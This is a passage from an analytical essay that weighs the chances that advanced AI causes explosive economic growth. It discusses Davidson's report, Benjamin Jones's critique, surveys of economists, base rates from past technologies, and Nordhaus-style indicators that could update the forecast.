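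Clancy suggests that if careful reasoning with models can't predict an economy transformed by a new technology, then intelligence may be less powerful than optimists assume, and so may highly intelligent machines. This is some reason for doubt, but AI systems doing research could correct their mistakes by running experiments, which forecasters can't do on the future. Clancy's stronger point is that such experiments take time.

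### Benjamin Jones's review and Hammond's doubt

Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones, reviewed Davidson's report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* (2021). He calls growth of 30% "very unlikely" but declines to give a number.

One of Jones's objections is to the argument that growth could rise tenfold because it has done so before, from 0.3% to 3%. The ratio depends on which ancient growth rate is used as the starting point. Starting from 0.03% gives a hundredfold rise, and starting from zero gives an infinite one, which would make growth of 300% or more seem to have a precedent. Jones prefers to measure the rise in percentage points. By that measure, growth has risen by about three points in the past, and another tenfold rise, of almost thirty points, would be unprecedented.

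Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss growth of 3%, and would have been wrong. He suggests counting only growth rates that past societies sustained while their economies doubled several times, which rules out the lowest starting points. His reply shows that looking strange isn't a good enough reason to dismiss growth of 30%. It doesn't show that ratios are the right measure, because one past success for a rule is weak evidence that it will work in the next case.

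Jones also estimates that 25 years of 30% growth would raise incomes roughly a thousandfold, although Americans today are only about 100 times as rich as people at the edge of starvation. He adds that firms would have to replace airports, vehicles and factories at an extraordinary pace, and that the owners and workers who lost out would resist. Davidson answers that much early progress supported larger populations instead of higher incomes, and that AI could raise output a lot without new infrastructure. If average consumption rose from $10,000 a year to the $1 million that some rich people consume, output per person would rise 100-fold, enough for about 18 years of 30% growth.

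Jones considers this a different argument from the one in the growth models, which are about the most advanced economies. Poor countries lag behind for reasons such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights, which AI would not obviously remove. Davidson thinks more skilled labour would still help, since highly skilled migrants to poor countries usually earn good salaries there. His answer shows that people could use far more output than they now have, but not that countries could produce it within 18 years.

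Jones and Davidson also disagree about partial automation. Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson gets a fourfold rise with an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds. Jones's figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37 in the same formula. A fourfold rise could sustain 30% growth for about five years, but a 50% rise could sustain it for only about a year and a half.

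By the end of the exchange, Jones finds 30% growth more plausible if it lasts for a limited period, such as a decade. A century of growth at that rate would multiply income about 250 billion times. In his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond also doubts growth of 30% "on a sustained basis", and he gives no probability either. A forecaster could agree with him and still give a fair chance to one year of explosive growth.

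### What surveys of economists can show

Surveys suggest that most economists expect growth far below explosive rates. In Christensen's 2018 survey, which Davidson describes, every growth expert was at least 90% confident that growth per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. A decade at 30% and seven decades at 2% would average about 5%, so these answers imply that the experts thought even one explosive decade unlikely. A single explosive year, however, would hardly affect the average.

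The survey had no questions about explosive growth or AI. It gave the experts growth data for the twentieth century but not the longer record, and they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Davidson reasonably treats their answers as evidence of what economists expect by default, not as a considered rejection of his argument.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey that did cover AI. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The median respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030 and annual US growth of 2.5%, according to the paper's abstract. Official and private forecasts put growth at 2.0% in the medium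 run and 1.7% in the long run.

On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026). In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks. This falls short of full automation, so a low growth forecast for this scenario would not contradict the growth models.

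A median also gives little information about unlikely outcomes. Someone who gives a 90% chance to growth of about 2.5% and a 10% chance to growth of 30% has the same median forecast as someone who rules out explosive growth. The survey is good evidence that economists expect a modest boost in the near future. To learn how they judge explosive growth, researchers would have to ask for its probability given full automation and allow several decades for it to happen.

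### The ignorance argument and the record of earlier technologies

Davidson also offers an argument, which he calls the ignorance story, for people who distrust all the models. Growth has risen greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, and people in 1600 could not have foreseen the industrial processes that later raised it. Someone who cannot explain the earlier rises is in a poor position to rule out another. The argument is also a reason not to expect explosive growth confidently, because that would require trusting a model.

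The argument justifies a probability above zero but gives very little guidance on how far above. If farming and industry were the only two great accelerations in about 12,000 years, the chance that another begins in any given 75 years is about 1%. The answer is very different if time is measured by the growth of output instead of in years. In Davidson's data, the growth rate has risen by about 40% on average each time world output doubled. At that pace, growth would rise from 3% to 30% after seven doublings, which would take about 75 years.

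Davidson uses the second approach to make a forecast, drawing future changes in the growth rate at random from past ones. He starts from today's actual growth because Roodman's model overstates it, at about 7%. This delays the median date of explosive growth by about 40 years from Roodman's 2043. The date also depends on how much weight old data get. Reducing the weight by 10% for each halving of output going back in time delays the median by a further 10 years, while a 30% reduction delays it by 190. Davidson considers the larger reduction unreasonable because it relies too heavily on the past 50 years.

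Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth without advanced AI at only 2%, although he thinks 5% to 10% could be reasonable. Almost all of his 30% estimate therefore comes from the theory of what AI would do, and very little from the ignorance story.

Recent technology also suggests a low base rate. Clancy points out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers transformed daily life while US growth stayed near 2% per person. If an event has never happened in n trials, a common rule estimates its chance in the next trial as 1/(n + 2). The estimated chance that the next technology causes explosive growth is 20% if we count only these three, but below 5% if we count 20 major technologies, so it depends on which technologies are comparable.

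Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the base rate is low for a typical new technology, such as fusion power. They think AI that could do all human work is different because labour could then be accumulated like capital. This is a good reason to depart from the base rate, but it applies fully only to full automation. Computers are a closer precedent for AI that does some tasks and leaves others to people. In one of Clancy's examples, automating 1% of research tasks each year frees just enough workers to offset research getting 1% harder, and growth stays at 2%.

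How far a forecaster should depart from the base rate depends on the strength of the evidence. To move from a base rate of 5% to Clancy's middle estimate of 15%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about three times as likely if full automation causes explosive growth as if it does not. Reaching Erdil and Besiroglu's minimum of 20% requires a ratio of almost 5, and reaching Besiroglu's 65% requires a ratio of about 35. The growth models are the main evidence available, and they share so many assumptions that a ratio of 5 seems easier to defend than one of 35. But a forecaster who starts from a base rate of 20% needs a ratio of only about 7 to reach 65%.

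### Observations that should change the forecast

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed tests for whether computing is about to sharply accelerate economic growth. In his model, the answer depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should approach 100%, as *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains. Other tests use wages and the price and quantity of capital.

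Davidson counts seven tests in Nordhaus's work, using US data up to 2014. Five suggested the economy was not moving towards explosive growth. The other two suggested it was, but so slowly that simply extending the trends would put explosive growth around 2100. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the tests every month and adds output growth, labour productivity and real interest rates to Nordhaus's list. On 1 July 2026 it reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Interest rates could give an early warning, because people who expect to be many times richer in ten years have little reason to save unless they earn a high return. But rates also rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing, and they may stay low if investors wrongly dismiss explosive growth.

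Negative readings should change the expected date more than the overall probability. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth a 5% chance within ten years, a 25% chance later this century and a 70% chance of not happening by 2100. Suppose also that the tests would be negative today with a probability of 40% if explosive growth is coming within ten years, 95% if it is coming later this century and 99% if it is not coming by 2100. After a negative reading, the chance of explosive growth within ten years falls from 5% to 2%, while the chance of it happening later this century stays at 25%. Similarly, Nordhaus's results lowered Davidson's probability of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed it for 2050 to 2100.

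The tests may also give little warning, because bottlenecks can keep capital's share low until machines have taken over nearly all tasks. A rising share would therefore be stronger evidence for explosive growth than a flat share is against it.

Recent US productivity data are more positive. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade. His estimate followed an official revision that cut the number of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000. In a workforce of roughly 160 million, that revision can explain only about a quarter of a percentage point of the growth. One good year is weak evidence of a new trend. Even a lasting rise to 2.7% would fit the modest boost that economists already expect, so it would do little to distinguish that forecast from explosive growth.

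More specific observations would change particular factors in the calculation. Falling prices for capable robots and for the computation that replaces a worker would raise the starting rate of growth. The chance of full automation would rise if the share of tasks left to people fell much faster than the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate. On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether countries have often spent many decades blocking innovations that would raise output something like tenfold. A forecaster who found several such historical cases should lower the chance that nothing else holds growth back.

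The most informative sign would be a group of factories, power plants and data centres that together produced most of their own replacements and doubled in size in under three years (the pace of 30% annual growth) with almost no additional human labour. Even one regional example would show that machines, energy and materials can expand at the required rate, which would be much stronger evidence than another model that assumes they can.
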